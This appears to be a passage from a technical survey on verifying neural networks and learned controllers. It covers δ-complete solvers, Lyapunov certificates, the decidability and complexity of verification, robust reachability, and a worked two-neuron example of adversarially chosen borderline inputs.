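A theorem in the companion paper closes this gap. Gao and colleagues describe an algorithm that reports either that a formula is true or that its δ-strengthening, which replaces g ≥ 0 by g ≥ δ, is false. If the algorithm answers "true" for the counterexample formula, a counterexample exists. If h is negative and δ is at most |h|, some rival leads by at least δ somewhere in the ball, so the strengthened formula is true and the algorithm must answer "true".

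We can therefore alternate the two algorithms and halve δ after each round. If h ≠ 0, one of them eventually settles the claim. If h = 0, the first always answers "δ-satisfiable", and the second never answers "true", because that requires a proof that the rival's lead is positive somewhere. The loop runs forever exactly when h = 0, so the combination is a quasi-decision procedure for robustness claims.

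The two approaches differ in what the user learns about claims with a tiny margin. If a quasi-decision procedure hits its time limit, the user learns nothing about h. If a δ-complete procedure stops without a certificate, it has proved that h ≤ δ, so a system that then withholds its label loses only true claims with margins of at most δ. Gao and colleagues think this loss is acceptable, because a system that would be unsafe under some small perturbation "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". The difference is smaller in practice, because δ-complete solvers can still take exponential time and their users set time limits too.

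The choice of δ also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves all labels unchanged but multiplies h by 1,000, so a tolerance of 0.01 means little until we know how large the scores are. Nor can a user find out in advance whether the tolerance will matter. Gao and colleagues call a formula δ-robust if it is true or stays false after δ-weakening, and they prove that no algorithm can recognise such formulas in general. (This definition is one-sided: the borderline equation x² − x + 0.25 = 0 counts as δ-robust because it has a solution.)

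### Learned controllers and the hole at the equilibrium

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and sets an input, such as the torque of a motor. It should bring the machine back to an equilibrium, a state in which nothing changes. One way to prove that it does is to find a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like stored energy. V is zero at the equilibrium. At every other state, V is positive and its rate of change along the machine's trajectory, V̇, is negative. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the machine returns to the equilibrium.

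A counterexample would be a state other than the equilibrium with V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0. At the equilibrium both quantities are zero, and close to it they are tiny. Suppose the state is a single number x that changes at the rate −x, and V = x², so that V̇ = −2x². With δ = 0.01, every x within 0.1 of zero satisfies the weakened condition V ≤ δ. A smaller δ shrinks this region but never removes it, so a δ-complete solver can answer "δ-satisfiable" for any positive δ and never has to certify V.

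*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) excludes a small ball around the equilibrium by requiring the sum of the squared state variables to be at least some ε. If V is a valid Lyapunov function, V and −V̇ have positive minimums on the remaining region, so the procedure must return "unsatisfiable" when δ is small enough. In the example, δ = 0.01 is small enough for any ε above 0.02.

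Their method trains V, a two-layer network with tanh activations, together with a control function that is usually linear. After each round of training, dReal searches for states that violate the conditions, and the learner adds these to its training data. The loop ends when dReal returns "unsatisfiable". A spurious counterexample does no harm, because it only adds a training example. In total, dReal's searches took 0.6 seconds for a pendulum and 0.2 seconds for a vehicle following a circular path, both with two state variables. They took 51 seconds for a ducted fan with six state variables and 458 seconds for a two-link robot with four.

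For the fan and the robot, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is exact only for the formula the solver receives, so these two proofs cover only the relaxed conditions. The hole is also not always negligible. For the robot, ε = 0.01 makes it a ball of radius 0.1 inside a verified region of radius 0.5.

Because dReal checked only states outside the ball, it also could not detect an error in the controller. To follow a circle, a vehicle has to keep its steering turned even when it is exactly on the path. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the published code for this vehicle used a controller without a constant term, which steers straight ahead at that point. The intended equilibrium was therefore not an equilibrium, and the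 guarantee of convergence was void.

One way to get a stronger guarantee about the hole is to cut out the region V ≤ c₁ instead of a ball, as Li and colleagues do. They verify that V falls along trajectories wherever its value is between c₁ and a larger value c₂. If trajectories also can't leave the domain, every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches the smaller region in finite time and stays there. With a ball, a trajectory could enter and leave again, because V takes different values on different parts of the ball's surface. In their experiments, the excluded region made up less than 0.1% of the region of attraction.

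*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) covers the missing region near the equilibrium with a different proof, which uses the eigenvalues of the linearised system to show that trajectories converge. dReal then has to check only the states farther out. The paper uses this combination to prove that a learned controller stabilises a levitating iron ball at the desired height.

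Another option is to weaken the definition of stability, so that a machine that starts close enough to the equilibrium only has to stay within a distance ε of it. This holds if V is at least α outside the ball of radius ε, at most some smaller β inside a smaller ball, and falling at some minimum rate outside the smaller ball. A trajectory that starts in the smaller ball cannot leave the larger one, because V would have to rise from β to α in a region where it is falling. These conditions leave some slack, so a δ-complete solver can verify them once δ is small enough. For safety statements about differential equations, *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) gives a complete set of proof rules, so every robustly valid statement of this kind has a formal proof.

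Excluding a neighbourhood works for controllers because the condition is borderline only at a single known state, which is also where the machine should be. A classifier has ties all along its decision boundaries, and an attacker can look for inputs near them, so a verifier has no comparable region it can safely ignore.

### Faster verifiers for controllers

Li and colleagues also replaced dReal with α,β-CROWN, a verifier built for neural networks. It bounds a function between two linear functions, whereas interval arithmetic bounds it between two constants. For x between 0 and 1, x − 1/4 ≤ x² ≤ x, and subtracting x gives the exact range of x² − x, from −1/4 to 0. These bounds prove x² − x + 0.3 ≥ 0 without splitting the interval, whereas the interval-halving procedure needed 32 pieces.

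| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Path tracking, narrow steering range | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |
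| Planar quadrotor | 6 | not reported | 209,504 s |

On the two-variable systems α,β-CROWN was about 30 to 10,000 times faster, but its running time rose from 4 seconds with two variables to 21 hours with four. The 58-hour run on the planar quadrotor gave a much weaker result. Li and colleagues verified only the thin ring where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, which shows that trajectories cannot leave the region V ≤ 0.2 but not that they converge. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables they had no proof, only simulations of more than a million trajectories, all of which converged.

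Their verification loop has no tolerance δ and no minimum box width. It keeps splitting boxes until the bounds are conclusive, so it resembles the procedure of Franek and colleagues more than dReal. If it finds a real violation, it adjusts the claim by raising c₁ or lowering c₂ to exclude the violating state, and everything it has already proved stays valid. It reports failure only if the two thresholds meet.

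More recent work extends these methods to disturbances. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, require V to fall under every disturbance up to a stated size, even one chosen by an adversary. A persistent disturbance can keep pushing the machine away from its equilibrium, so they prove only that the machine eventually stays within a certain distance of it. Their verifier uses limits on second and third derivatives to tighten its bounds. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) learns controllers and certificates for systems with random disturbances, but still reaches only five dimensions.

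A barrier function proves safety without proving convergence. It is negative at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones, and no trajectory may cross the surface where it is zero. This condition can be borderline if trajectories may run exactly along the surface. Requiring them to turn back at a surface slightly further inside leaves room for error. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports that linear bounds outperform existing tools based on solvers like dReal and can handle much larger networks. For barrier functions that are ReLU networks, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient, so failing it proves that a candidate is not a valid barrier.

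*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents that verifier as a general tool for control problems, and Lyapunov conditions have become a standard test for verifiers. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) requires proofs on random rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which avoid the equilibrium. To keep the problem to a single kind of nonlinearity, its designers replaced the physics of a planar quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to imitate it. A certificate therefore applies to the imitation, and it carries over to the real aircraft only if V̇ is far enough below zero to stay negative despite the difference between the two.

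## Proofs about neural networks: what cannot be decided, and what a tolerance restores

A verifier may fail to settle a robustness claim because no algorithm can settle all such claims, or only because it ran out of time. Undecidability would be a strong reason to give up on borderline claims, but it affects fewer neural networks than Richardson's theorem might suggest. Whether it applies depends on the activation function, the arithmetic, and whether the network runs once or repeatedly.

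### ReLU networks that run once

For a given input, each unit of a ReLU network is on if it receives a positive number and off otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear function, and the inputs that produce this pattern form a region with flat sides. Finding the original label's smallest lead in such a region is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly and exactly. A network with 50 ReLU units has at most 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵. An algorithm that checks every pattern finds the exact margin h, even when h is zero.

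Bollig instead writes the claim as a formula that contains only addition and comparisons. He decides such formulas with Büchi automata, which are finite machines that read infinitely long strings, in this case the digits of real numbers. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, traces the underlying result to a theorem about real addition that Sontag proved in 1985. The theorem applies because the weights are known numbers, so the formula never multiplies two unknowns.

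The difficulty is time. An input that gets the wrong label, together with its pattern of on and off units, is a short proof that a claim is false, so the search for a counterexample is in NP. It is also NP-complete, and a network from Wurm's paper shows why. Take a logical puzzle with m clauses such as "a or b or not c", each of which joins three conditions. Finding out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause is a standard NP-complete problem. Wurm's network has one input z for each variable. For the condition "a", two ReLU units compute

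2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1),

which rises from 0 at z = ½ to 1 at z = 1. Two more units do the same for "not a" as z falls from ½ to 0. The network adds the three values in each clause, caps each sum at 1, and adds up the clauses. When every input is 0 or 1, the output M is the number of satisfied clauses. Wurm proves that an input with values in between never scores higher than the 0/1 input it rounds to.

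This network is easy to turn into a robustness claim. Let one class have the constant score m − ½ and its rival the score M, and let x₀ be the input with every coordinate at ½, where M is 0. The ball of radius ½ around x₀ contains every input with coordinates between 0 and 1. If no choice satisfies all the clauses, M is at most m − 1 and the margin is at least ½. If some choice does, M reaches m and the margin is −½. The claim is therefore never borderline, but settling it is as hard as solving the puzzle, so restricting attention to robust claims does not reduce the worst-case difficulty for ReLU networks.

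Random changes to the weights do not remove the hardness either. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian about networks with a little independent random noise added to every weight and bias. No sound and complete verifier takes polynomial time on average over this noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. Restricting networks to a few inputs does not help. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four units in each layer. Such networks can still be deep, and the time needed grows with the depth.

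"NP-complete" does not mean "takes exponential time". Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, reports the refutation of the conjecture that logical puzzles of this kind need exponential time in the worst case. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is the P versus NP problem, which Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still treated as unsolved in late November. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that complexity theorists have long regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

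### Uncertain weights

A user may also want to know whether a claim holds under every change to the weights up to a certain size, for instance because faulty memory could alter them. This question is harder because the weights are now unknowns, and each unit multiplies them by other unknowns, so the formula contains polynomials and Sontag's theorem no longer applies. Wurm proves that finding a bad combination of weights and input is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is true even if the network has no activation functions and each weight can vary only within a narrow interval, although the same networks are easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

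Tarski's method still decides such questions, but a lower bound on the margin is often enough. If the weight changes shift each score by less than half of this bound, the claim remains true, so we don't need to search the possible weights.

### Sigmoid and tanh networks

The sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) and the related function tanh are smooth activation functions built from exponentials, so a network that uses them cannot be split into finitely many linear pieces. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) connect the verification of such networks to a question that Tarski left open: does a decision method still exist if formulas about the real numbers may also contain the exponential function? They prove that an algorithm can decide all verification queries about networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units if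 and only if such a method exists. NLReLU is the less common activation function ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

One direction of the proof translates queries about a network into formulas with exponentials. Each equation y = σ(x) becomes (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and similar equations replace tanh and NLReLU. A method for deciding formulas with exponentials would therefore decide every query about the network.

For the other direction, Isac and colleagues have to build multiplication and exponentials out of network units. They start with the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1, the inverse functions satisfy

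σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x) and 2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x),

and the NLReLU of x is ln(1 + x). If we subtract the second expression from the first and add the NLReLU, everything cancels except ln x. At x = 0.5, for example, the three parts are 0, 1.099 and 0.405, and 0 − 1.099 + 0.405 is −0.693, which is ln 0.5 up to rounding. A query can't run a unit backwards, but it can ask for values a and b with σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x, which has the same effect.

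Logarithms can then express multiplication, because c = a·b for positive numbers means ln c = ln a + ln b. Combining the two gives the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had already shown that a decision method for formulas with this function would also answer Tarski's question, and that an algorithm can rewrite any such formula using only "there is". This rewriting matters because a verification query is also a "there is" statement.

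The proof needs NLReLU to recover the logarithm, a requirement Isac and colleagues hope to remove. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh units, they have therefore shown only that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, not the converse. They also cite an earlier result that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

The queries in the proof are also broader than robustness claims because they contain exact equations, such as a requirement that two units output the same number. Isac and colleagues show how to reduce a whole query to requiring that one output be at least zero. The equation y = 0 then becomes −ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) ≥ 0. The left-hand side is −|y|, which is never positive, so any solution must make it exactly zero, and the proof relies on these borderline cases.

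For a robustness claim about a ball, the interval-halving procedure of Franek and colleagues gives an answer whenever h ≠ 0, whatever the answer to Tarski's question. To become a full decision procedure, it needs only a way to recognise ties (h = 0). This may be hard even at a single input, because the scores are sums of nested exponentials. Computing more digits eventually reveals any difference between two scores, but no number of digits proves them equal. Schanuel's conjecture would help, since it is roughly the claim that exponentials have no algebraic coincidences except the obvious ones.

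Neither problem appears to have been solved by September 2026. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) assumes Schanuel's conjecture for the real numbers to show that a proposed list of axioms settles every statement about exponentials. *Raising to powers on the unit circle* (2026) also states Schanuel's conjecture as a conjecture, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) describes a positive answer to Tarski's question as conjectural. The problems may not stay open for long, given that Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP soon after proving the generalised Riemann hypothesis. But even a positive answer to Tarski's question would only make it possible to settle exact ties, which a certifier does not need to do.

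### The gap between δ and 2δ

Bournez and colleagues avoid the question of ties by building a tolerance into the problem. Their definition uses a network N, a region of allowed inputs and a region of wrong outputs. For a robustness claim, the allowed inputs are the ball around x₀, and an output is wrong if a rival scores at least as high as c. Let D be the smallest distance between the wrong region and any output N can produce on the ball. An algorithm for δ-robust verification must answer "yes" (there is a violation, or nearly one) if D ≤ δ, and "no" if D > 2δ.

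Between δ and 2δ, either answer is acceptable. Complexity theorists call this a promise problem. The definition assumes that no input falls into the gap, and allows any behavior from the algorithm if one does. The table compares this problem with a δ-complete procedure whose tolerance applies to the same distance D, and with a quasi-decision procedure.

| Distance D | Is the claim true? | δ-robust verification | δ-complete procedure | Quasi-decision procedure |
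|---|---|---|---|---|
| D > 2δ | yes | "no" | "unsatisfiable" | "true" |
| δ < D ≤ 2δ | yes | either | "unsatisfiable" | "true" |
| 0 < D ≤ δ | yes | "yes" | either | "true" |
| D = 0 | no | "yes" | "δ-satisfiable" | "false", or runs forever if h = 0 |

When D is positive but at most δ, the network makes no mistake anywhere in the ball, yet a correct algorithm for δ-robust verification must answer "yes", reporting a violation. That answer is false if it is taken as a verdict on the original claim, and a quasi-decision procedure must never give a false verdict.

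False alarms don't make certification unsound, because an algorithm that meets the definition can answer "no" only if D > δ. A "no" therefore proves that the claim is true, with some room for error. With two classes, D equals h/√2 whenever h is positive, so if δ is 0.01, every claim with a margin above about 0.028 must get a certificate.

The gap also makes proposed violations easy to check, for the same reason as in the grid algorithm of Gao and colleagues. Someone who claims that D ≤ δ can name an input. A computer can then evaluate the network at that input with a total error below δ/2 and check whether the computed distance is below 1.5δ.

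This puts δ-robust verification in NP, and Bournez and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for networks with at most six units per layer. The activation function can be any continuous, non-polynomial function with a non-zero slope at some point, provided that the function and a limit on its steepness are both quick to compute. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU, a common choice in language models, qualify. The tolerance therefore replaces a problem that may be undecidable with one in the same complexity class as ReLU verification. The new problem is no easier than ReLU verification, even though the algorithm may give either answer inside the gap.

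### Networks in finite precision

A network on a computer receives numbers with a fixed number of bits, so a ball contains only finitely many inputs, and an algorithm could run the program on each of them. This settles every claim about the deployed network, whatever its activation function, and it detects exact ties because it compares two stored numbers. But it is rarely practical, because there are usually too many inputs. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, a radius of 0.01 lets each pixel move by up to two levels either way. Each pixel can then take five values, which gives 5⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

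Finite precision can make verification harder in theory. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete for networks in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic with bit-vector specifications, which describe inputs and outputs as strings of bits. For some of these problems, there may be no short proof that a violation exists. Plain robustness claims are easier because, if the number format is fixed, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the program once and comparing the scores. The search for a counterexample is therefore still in NP.

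A claim about the deployed network is therefore never undecidable. But most verifiers analyze the ideal network, and rounding can make their results false for the deployed one.

### Networks that run over and over

A neural controller runs once per time step, and each of its actions changes the state the controller receives next. Bournez and colleagues study the simplest version of such a loop, in which a ReLU network N with four inputs and four outputs repeatedly takes its own output as its next input. All values lie between 0 and 1. The reachability question is whether some starting point in a given region ever leads to a given target region, such as a set of unsafe states.

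| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity of reachability |
|---|---|
| T steps, with T written as tally marks | NP-complete |
| T steps, with T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

The notation matters because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the question. A limit of one million takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits, so a time bound based on length allows far fewer steps to follow the same trajectory in binary. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. The hardest problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved this for the hardest problems in NP.

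The proof makes the network imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Two of the four coordinates store the tape as base-4 numbers, one for each side of the machine's current position. Each 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1, and each 1 becomes the digit 3, so a tape that begins 101 becomes a number that begins 0.313. A number for an endless tape lies between 1/3 and 1/2 if it starts with the digit 1, and between 5/6 and 1 if it starts with 3. The output of a ReLU network can't jump, but it can change gradually between 1/2 and 5/6, where no tape's number falls, so the network can compute the first digit exactly. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting that digit leaves a number that starts with the next one.

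Most numbers between 0 and 1 also contain the digit 0 or 2 and don't correspond to any tape. A verifier still has to consider them, because the starting region is usually a whole box. Earlier constructions worked only for valid tapes, and a continuous function that converts every point of a box into a valid tape must convert them all into the same one. Bournez and colleagues use the fourth coordinate to flag invalid digits. It starts at zero, rises when the simulated machine reads one, and never falls. If the target region requires this coordinate to be zero, only computations that read no invalid digits can reach it. An algorithm that decided reachability without a step limit would also decide whether any given program ever stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

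The reachability question falls outside the theorems of Franek and colleagues because the number of steps is a variable with no upper limit. Its undecidability also depends on perfect precision. The symbol k places from the machine's current position is stored as the k-th base-4 digit of a coordinate, so changing that coordinate by 4⁻ᵏ can alter the symbol. For a symbol thirty places away, a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ is enough. If each coordinate has only 32 bits, the network has at most 2¹²⁸ states, so every trajectory revisits a state within 2¹²⁸ steps and reachability is decidable.

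### Reachability under small noise

*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) describes an informal conjecture among verification researchers, who had noticed that their tools usually stopped even on problems that are undecidable in general. They conjectured that undecidability comes from systems that are sensitive to tiny disturbances, and never occurs in real systems. Fränzle made one version of this conjecture precise in a 1999 paper on hybrid systems, the paper that introduced quasi-decision procedures. Noise of a fixed size makes nearby states indistinguishable, so a bounded region contains only finitely many distinguishable states.

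Asarin and Bouajjani used the idea to define perturbed reachability for several kinds of system. Suppose a system moves from x to f(x) at each step. In the ε-perturbed system, each step may end anywhere within ε of f(x). A target is reachable under perturbation if, for every positive ε, some trajectory of the ε-perturbed system gets within ε of it. A system is robust if every target reachable under perturbation is also reachable without it.

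Under the rule f(x) = x/2, a system that starts at x = 1 moves through 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and never reaches 0. But for every ε the trajectory eventually comes within ε of 0, so 0 is reachable under perturbation and the system isn't robust. By contrast, with ε = 0.1, no perturbed trajectory comes within 0.1 of the target 3/4, because every state after the start is below 0.6.

For a robust system on a bounded region, two searches running side by side decide reachability. One follows the exact trajectory and stops if it arrives at the target. The other tries to prove that the target is unreachable by dividing the region into small cells and drawing an arrow from each cell to every cell where a slightly perturbed step could end. If no chain of arrows leads from the start to the target, the target is unreachable. Otherwise, the search tries again with smaller cells. In a robust system, an unreachable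 target stays unreachable under perturbations of up to some positive ε, so the second search succeeds once the cells are small enough compared with ε.

For the halving rule, the search finds the proof for 3/4 but runs forever looking for one for 0. The procedure never gives a wrong answer, and it fails to stop only if arbitrarily small noise would change the answer from "unreachable" to "reachable". In this it is much like a quasi-decision procedure for formulas. The definition of robustness is one-sided because noise only adds trajectories, but it covers the direction that matters for safety. If the target is a set of unsafe states, a robust system that is safe stays safe under small enough noise.

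Noise also limits memory. In the simulated Turing machine, noise of 4⁻ⁿ makes the tape unreliable beyond about n places from the current position. Asarin and Bouajjani define a perturbed Turing machine as one whose symbols can change at any moment if they are more than n places from the current position. A computation that survives these changes for some n can't depend on unlimited storage, and unlimited storage is what makes the halting problem undecidable.

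### What robustness costs

Orponen wrote in 1997 that the effects of noise on analogue computation were far from understood, and Bournez and Campagnolo, in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), thought this was still largely true. Results on the computational complexity of robust reachability came later. Blanc and Bournez call a system polynomially robust if noise of size 2^(−q(n)) never changes the answer, where n is the length of the question and q is a polynomial. They prove that reachability for such systems is in PSPACE if f is quick to compute and stretches distances by at most a fixed factor.

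The proof uses the same cells. With noise of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, each coordinate needs roughly 100 bits, so a program can easily store the address of a cell, though there are far too many cells to list. To check whether a long chain of arrows joins two cells, the program tries every possible halfway cell and checks each half in the same way, reusing its memory. This takes little memory but may take an enormous amount of time. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, proves that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, so no general method can do much better unless every PSPACE problem is easy. She proves corresponding results for systems that evolve continuously in time.

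Blanc and Bournez use a different kind of robustness and show that deciding reachability takes only polynomial time if the answer also stays the same when trajectories are limited to polynomial length. A controller that always settles quickly could plausibly satisfy a condition like this, but a simulated computer that runs for exponentially many steps does not.

Users can't in general test whether their system is robust before they start. Asarin and Bouajjani proved that perturbed reachability is undecidable. An algorithm can confirm that the target is unreachable under some amount of noise, but no algorithm can always confirm that it is reachable under every amount.

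Some definitions of robustness don't restore decidability. Henzinger and Raskin proved in 2000 that two standard problems remain undecidable even if a system can't distinguish trajectories that are similar enough: whether a timed automaton (a finite machine with clocks) accepts every possible sequence of timed events, and whether a hybrid system whose clocks may drift has any accepted trajectory. In their model, an accepted trajectory has to be surrounded by a tube of other accepted trajectories, but the tube can be arbitrarily thin, so a system can still store unlimited information in ever finer details of its timing. Asarin and Bouajjani's definition of robustness rules out this kind of storage because it requires that some fixed amount of noise can act at every step without changing the answer.

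## A calculation: borderline claims about a two-neuron network when an adversary picks the input

A network with two neurons is small enough for us to calculate what borderline claims cost and what an adversary gains by seeking them out. The network below is an invented example, and its figures are calculations made for it, not published results. It has one input x, two hidden neurons that compute tanh(2x) and tanh(x), and the output

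N(x) = c − tanh(2x) + tanh(x),

where c is a constant. Let N be the lead of class A over class B, so the label is A where N is positive and B where it is negative.

To find the smallest lead, write t for tanh(x). Then tanh(2x) = 2t/(1 + t²), so

tanh(2x) − tanh(x) = t(1 − t²)/(1 + t²).

The derivative of the right-hand side is zero where t⁴ + 4t² − 1 = 0, which gives t² = √5 − 2 and x ≈ 0.531. The difference between the two neurons peaks there at about 0.30028, so the claim that A wins everywhere between 0 and 1 has margin h = c − 0.30028. The claim is borderline only at c ≈ 0.30028, true for larger c and false for smaller c.

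### What a small margin costs

Interval-halving cuts the range into pieces and bounds N on each. Because tanh is increasing, N on a piece from a to b is at least c − tanh(2b) + tanh(a). For c = 0.4 and eight pieces, the bound on the piece from 0.375 to 0.5 is 0.4 − 0.7616 + 0.3584 = −0.0032, slightly below zero, so eight pieces are not enough to certify the claim. With sixteen pieces, the lowest bound is 0.05, which certifies it.

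| c | Margin | Equal pieces needed | Pieces needed if only undecided ones are split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0997 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.31 | 0.0097 | 128 | 34 |
| 0.301 | 0.0007 | 2,048 | about 140 |
| exactly borderline | 0 | never finishes | never finishes |

The bound is too low because it combines the value of tanh(2x) at the right end of the piece with that of tanh(x) at the left end. Near the minimum, this error is about 0.76 times the width of the piece. The pieces therefore have to be narrower than about 1.3 times the margin, and a margin ten times smaller needs about ten times as many pieces. For c = 0.301, the width has to be below about 0.00094, so 1/1,024 is slightly too large and the procedure has to halve the pieces once more.

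As before, the amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of variables. If a margin of 0.01 requires 128 pieces per variable, ten variables require about 10²¹ boxes.

Splitting only the undecided pieces reduces the work, because most of the range is settled early. For a margin h, the undecided pieces around a rounded minimum lie within a distance proportional to √h and must have a width proportional to h, so there are about 1/√h of them per variable. Dividing the margin by 100 therefore multiplies the work by about 10 with one variable, by 100 with two and by 10¹⁰ with ten. Linear bounds like those of α,β-CROWN need fewer pieces, because their error shrinks with the square of the width. Pieces with a width proportional to √h are then narrow enough, so the number of pieces near the minimum hardly depends on the margin, although it still grows exponentially with the number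 of variables. These estimates assume a smooth lead with a single minimum, and a large network can behave worse.

### An input chosen for its tie

When c = 0.29, B wins between x ≈ 0.4253 and x ≈ 0.6503, by at most 0.0103, and A wins everywhere else. At x₀ = 0.2, the label is A and the critical radius is about 0.225.

A robustness claim with radius 0.2 covers inputs from 0 to 0.4. The smallest lead in this range is 0.0059, and splitting the range into 64 equal pieces is enough to certify the claim. With radius 0.25, the range extends to 0.45, where B leads by 0.0044. The procedure refutes this claim with 128 pieces, but a user could also refute it by evaluating the network once, at 0.45.

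Suppose an adversary knows that the system always checks radius 0.2. The adversary solves N(x₀ + 0.2) = 0 and submits x₀ ≈ 0.2253. The range then ends exactly where A and B tie. However finely the procedure divides the range, the last piece has a lower bound below zero and an upper bound above zero, so the check never finishes.

Anyone who can query the scores can locate the tie by bisection, and about fifty queries give sixteen digits. But nobody can submit the exact input. At the tie, t solves t³ + 0.29t² − t + 0.29 = 0, so t is an algebraic number, and so is e²ˣ = (1 + t)/(1 − t). A nineteenth-century theorem of Lindemann then implies that x is not algebraic, so it isn't a fraction. Every finite decimal therefore misses the tie, and the check eventually stops.

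The adversary can still choose how long certification takes. The input 0.2253 has a margin of about 0.000003, and certifying it takes 131,072 equal pieces. Each further correct digit multiplies the number of pieces by about ten. A verifier that splits only undecided pieces is much harder to delay. The lead crosses zero at a nonzero slope, so at most about five pieces near the end remain undecided after each halving, and the whole check takes fewer than 100 pieces. Even with sixteen correct digits, it would take only a few hundred, provided the arithmetic is precise enough. Double-precision arithmetic isn't, because its rounding errors exceed such a tiny margin.

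For a ReLU network with rational weights, the adversary can often choose an input that produces an exact tie. If the lead is 3/8 − ReLU(x) and the radius is 1/8, the input 1/4 does this. Interval-halving then runs forever, but an exact method for ReLU networks detects the tie.

The adversary cannot obtain a false certificate in any of these cases, because the bounds are valid no matter who chose x₀. The label doesn't change either, and at x₀ = 0.2253, A leads by about 0.089.

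An adversary can also prevent certification without using a borderline input. Any input between 0.2253 and 0.4253 has a genuine counterexample within 0.2, so the verifier refutes the claim. The same is true of any input in B's region, which is too narrow to contain a ball of radius 0.2, and any input just beyond it. In total, inputs from 0.2253 to 0.8503 get no certificate, which is 62.5% of the range from 0 to 1. A borderline input adds only delay, but this can still do harm if the system has no time limit, because one request could occupy a processor indefinitely while others wait.

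### The engineering argument

The case for ignoring borderline claims goes back to Fränzle's *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999). Its method for proving safety fails only on "pathological, practically uninteresting cases", in which the system is safe only if there is no noise. A real machine is unlikely to be free of noise. Franek and colleagues argue similarly that production is imprecise, and Gao and colleagues argue that a system is dangerous if a small perturbation would make it unsafe.

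Gao and colleagues' practical rule is to set δ to the error that the system is meant to tolerate. They don't extend the argument to theorem proving, where no physical system is involved and a one-sided error isn't directly useful. Fränzle, Chen and Kröger (2019) note in their survey of hybrid-system verification, *In Memory of Oded Maler*, that engineers routinely work with safety margins. No algorithm can tell in general whether a hybrid system is robust, but they consider this a minor obstacle because barely meeting a requirement may count as "bad engineering practice".

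Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) build the argument into a logical language in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*. Claims to be proved must use strict inequalities, such as x > 0, and assumptions must use weak ones, such as x ≥ 0. They consider the difference between strict and weak inequalities irrelevant in practice for physical systems. A controller can't test whether a measured quantity is exactly v, because that would take infinitely many decimal places, but it can test whether the quantity is within 0.1 of v. With these restrictions, every true statement that a system can reach some state has a proof, even if the system may run for an unlimited time. A robustness claim already has the required form, because its ball is closed and its lead is strict.

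The argument works well when the designer is responsible for the borderline case. If c = 0.30028, the network barely meets its requirement on the range from 0 to 1, and a sensible designer would retrain it to get a larger lead. At c = 0.29 and x₀ = 0.2253, however, the network is ordinary. The tie results from the combination of an input and a radius, and the designer chose only the radius.

Even so, the argument leads to the right verdict on the adversary's input. A slightly larger input, 0.2254, has a real counterexample within 0.2 of it, so a user loses almost nothing if the system also refuses to certify 0.2253. The papers don't discuss adversaries who choose the formula, but this part of their reasoning doesn't depend on who chose it. However, it only justifies refusing the certificate, and a program that runs forever never issues a refusal.

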